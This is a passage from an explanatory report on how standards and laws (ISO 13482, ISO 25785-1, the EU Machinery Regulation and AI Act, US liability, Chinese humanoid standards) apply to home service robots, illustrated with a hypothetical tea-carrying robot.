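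A maker could also have the software refuse any task the maker has not assessed. The intended use would then limit what the robot does, but only to the extent that the robot can recognise the task it is given. Without such limits, a general-purpose robot does not satisfy the assumption behind the rules. Adding them brings it closer to doing so but makes it less general than advertised.

### ISO 13482 and its successor

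ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots such as the tea carrier. It allows for robots sometimes making wrong decisions, but requires that those decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. The maker can improve the reliability of the decisions or limit the damage from bad ones. A better camera would help the tea carrier tell a child from a cushion, while a lid on the tea would protect the child even if the robot confused the two. The standard also covers robots that touch people, so the maker has to ensure that contact is safe instead of ruling it out.

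The successor covers service robots in general, both personal and professional. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting formal approval, and does not appear to have published it since. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the successor.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier version of the new text, drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds cybersecurity and the use of lifts. It treats a robot's wrong decisions as one source of harm among many. The clause on "autonomous decisions and actions" has the same structure as the clauses on noise or the robot's shape: safe design, then safeguards, then information for users, then checks that the measures work. To decide how reliable a safety function must be, the maker considers how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether people could avoid it.

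The draft separates collisions from physical contact during interaction, and defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. The maker of the tea carrier would presumably allow the older person to touch the gripper when taking the cup, but not allow a child to hang from the arm. A child might do so anyway, so the maker still has to treat that contact as a hazard.

According to a footnote, makers should check whether standard figures, such as how fast people approach a machine, suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". The draft mainly covers human safety, so it offers little protection to the dog, except where an accident with the dog could also hurt a person.

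### Robots that fall over without power

ISO 25785-1 deals with the danger that a balancing robot will fall on someone if it loses power. It applies to any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, including four-legged robots and ones that balance on wheels.

According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade body A3, said in February 2026 that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. Robots differ in their numbers of arms and legs, she said, and some have wheels, so the working group defined its subject by what happens when the power fails. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Franklin expected publication around May 2028 and called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard. ISO had a committee draft by June 2026.

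ISO 25785-1 leaves out homes because it was meant to fill a gap in industrial standards. According to the original proposal, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment in 2025, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the main industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. ISO 25785-1 applies only where the public has no access or restricted access, and refers makers of other mobile robots to standards such as ISO 13482.

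An industrial standard can also assume more about the people nearby. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the revised industrial standard ISO 10218-1, does not cover settings open to the public, people of all ages or non-working adults. An employer can train staff and mark off a zone where a humanoid might fall, which a family cannot do in a living room.

So if the tea carrier had legs, its maker would have to rely mainly on ISO 13482. The 2024 draft of its successor has clauses on instability while travelling, while carrying loads and after a collision. But the most detailed work on falling robots is for workplaces with trained adults, and it will probably appear about two years after the first home humanoids go on sale. A maker is still free to use the methods from that work for a home robot.

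Another new standard sets out how to test the movement of legged service robots. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), a Russian news report on the standard, describes tests on level ground, stairs, slopes and obstacles. These tests let buyers compare how well robots walk, but they do not establish what happens to a child beside a robot that falls.

### Supervision and learning in the EU Machinery Regulation

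Standards are usually voluntary, although customers and regulators can make them hard to avoid. The EU's Machinery Regulation is law, and it applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document notes.

The regulation has new requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. CEMA, which represents European makers of farm machinery, explains that such a machine can have a supervisor who monitors it in autonomous mode. The machine sends the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. This arrangement suits a tractor working alone in a field. In the home, the supervisor might be the older person's daughter, at work with a phone. She could stop a robot stuck on the rug, but an alert about a tipping cup would reach her too late to prevent a spill.

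For machines that learn, the regulation covers foreseeable changes in behaviour as well as foreseeable use. The consultancy IBF Solutions quotes the requirement that the risk assessment include hazards "foreseeable at the time of placing" the machine on the market as "an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. For example, the tea carrier drives through doorways at full speed after 11 trips without meeting a dog. Its maker wrote the learning rule and could calculate this change before the sale, so the maker has to assess it.

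A vision-language-action model that keeps training in the home is harder to fit into this wording. It might learn to save time by passing the cup over the child's head, a change that nobody intended and perhaps nobody could have foreseen. The maker could avoid the problem by limiting what the robot may learn, for example by fixing the height at which it carries the cup near people.

Some machines also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* lists two properties that identify the AI products subject to this check: machine learning that ensures a safety function, and self-evolving behaviour. It is unclear whether a model that stops learning at the factory is "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek thinks it may be, if its training lets it respond flexibly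 to new inputs. That reading would subject many more products to the check, and Intertek sells services to the companies affected, so makers should not treat it as settled law. But the stricter reading has a sensible purpose, because a camera system that has learned to recognise children can miss one whether or not it is still learning.

These rules give makers a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions. A maker that uses a laser scanner and a fixed rule to stop the robot may avoid the independent check. But a learned planner could send the robot past the child with an open cup, and the notified body might never examine that planner.

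A home robot may also fall outside the regulation. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* shows that the Commission's 2021 proposal excluded household appliances for domestic use that the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment covered. A maker would therefore have to determine whether a humanoid that makes tea is a household appliance, like a robot vacuum, or another kind of machine used in a home.

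### Where the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. These requirements were due to apply directly to AI in machinery, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed that when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, moves machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

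| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in listed uses outside product law |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and the equivalent rules for machinery |

Until then, makers of machinery can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI meets the health and safety requirements. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards the Commission requested has appeared, on quality management.

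Supporters of the move wanted to spare makers from assessing the same product under two laws. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted to take all regulated products out of the Act for this reason during the negotiations. The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that machinery now has no AI-specific rules for two years. It gives the example of a forklift whose emergency brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why.

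The confederation is right that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will copy the requirements across. The two-year wait is a weaker objection, because the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products do not apply until August 2028 either, and machines must still meet general safety requirements in the meantime, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out.

The Act's definition of a safety component could matter more for home robots than the dates. It includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, such as a child detector, and any component whose failure would endanger people. A planner that decides when to carry hot tea could fall into the second group even if its maker never described it as a safety feature.

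### The United States: liability after an injury

European law deals with most safety questions before a robot is sold, while in the United States many of them may be left to the courts after someone is hurt. A product liability litigator wrote on the legal site Mondaq in July 2026 that "no coherent U.S. regulatory framework governs" humanoid robots in homes.

If the tea carrier scalds a visiting child, the child's family could argue that the robot had a design defect, that this particular robot had a manufacturing defect, or that the maker failed to warn them. The litigator thinks all three arguments apply to home robots, but none fits them exactly.

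| Argument | What the family would claim | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The robot should never carry an open hot drink near a child | If the robot has learned since the sale, which version is the design? |
| Manufacturing defect | This robot's wrist sensor was faulty | Several companies supplied the parts and the AI model |
| Failure to warn | Nobody told them it might not recognise a child | The maker has to know the robot's limits to describe them |

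How hard it is to examine the design after an accident depends on whether the robot's model keeps learning after delivery. Many learned models stay fixed, although the litigator describes home humanoids as rewriting themselves through experience. An expert could rerun a fixed model in a copy of the living room, but if the model trains in the home, the version that caused the accident may no longer exist unless the robot saved it. The family would also need the sensor data and the record of the robot's decisions, most of which the maker would probably hold.

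Failure to warn may be the easiest of the three to argue. The litigator says that 1X's NEO is roughly 60–70% autonomous, with a remote operator doing the rest, and asks whether buyers understand this. A warning that gave only the percentage would not tell a parent whether anyone was watching when the robot picked up a hot cup.

Insurance has a similar gap. A homeowner's policy might cover the visitor's injury, but the maker's policy was probably not written for a product that changes its behaviour after the sale. Many policies do not mention AI, so the family and the maker may not learn what their policies cover until after a claim.

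Liability can still make robots safer, since a maker that expects to pay damages for scalds has a reason to fit a lid. It can also cover accidents that the rules' writers did not foresee. But it works slowly, and only after somebody has been hurt.

### China: numbers for what a humanoid should manage

China is writing standards for humanoids as a separate product category. A national standards system presented in early 2026 has six parts, including one on safety and ethics. Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* reports that more than 120 research institutes and companies worked on it. In August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for grading what humanoids can do. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) says the draft defines humanoids partly by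 their ability to perform complex tasks autonomously.

The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) explains them with a task much like the tea trip, in which a robot picks up a cup of water and hands it to a seated person two metres away. The standards give figures for the parts of such a task:

- a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people
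- at least 200 updates per second on the state of the robot's own body
- at least 90% success when one arm grasps a rigid object, and 85% for objects that are soft or break easily
- at least 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information for decisions

E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the Beijing centre that led drafting of the part on movement, describes such figures as minimum requirements. A common minimum is useful to buyers because companies have so far measured the same abilities in different ways. But 90% is a low requirement for a robot that serves hot tea. At five trips a day, a robot that only just met it would fail to grasp the cup properly about once every two days.

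The speed limit is closer to a safety rule, but it does not reduce the energy of a fall, which is far greater than that of a slow walk. Grading capabilities does not solve this problem either, because a robot's weight, and therefore the energy of its fall, does not depend on how well it handles objects.

### Regulating by level of autonomy or by hazard

A government that wanted one set of rules for home robots could base them on how autonomous a robot is. The more a robot does without a person, the more its maker would have to prove. These rules would be fairly easy to explain, and they would be stricter for robots that work alone, with nobody to correct their mistakes.

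The alternative is to base the rules on the harm a robot could do in a particular use. The two approaches lead to different results even for ordinary robots.

| Robot and task | Rules based on level of autonomy | Rules based on hazard and use |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaning an empty flat | Strict, because nobody supervises it | Light, because it is small and slow |
| Tea carrier bringing folded towels by itself | Strict | Moderate, because it could still hit someone |
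| Tea carrier bringing hot tea by itself | Strict | Strict |
| Humanoid bringing hot tea under remote control | Light | Strict |

The last row is the most serious problem for rules based on autonomy. A heavy humanoid that loses power falls the same way whether a program or a person was steering it. ISO 25785-1 focuses on falling, yet it excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.

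Rules based on a robot's level of autonomy would also reward makers for employing operators who did very little. If having a nominal supervisor lowered a robot's level, a maker could assign one person to 50 robots and face lighter rules than a competitor whose unsupervised robot was safer.

Regulating by hazard requires somebody to find the hazards, and a home has too many to list. Classifying robots by level of autonomy does not solve this problem, because a regulator who knows that a robot works without an operator still does not know whether it will carry hot tea or towels. Makers can also exploit rules based on use by stating a narrow intended use and selling the robot to everyone. Regulators could respond by judging the robot on the tasks its software allows.

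Hazard-based rules still have to take autonomy into account, because it affects whether people can avoid harm. In ISO's 2024 draft, autonomy would be part of assessing whether harm is avoidable. An adult who approves each trip the robot makes with a hot drink can first move a child out of the way. If the robot sets off without approval, the maker has to rely more on the lid, the route and the stopping distance. A regulator could therefore require evidence for each dangerous task, and ask separately who is supposed to notice a problem and how much time they would have.
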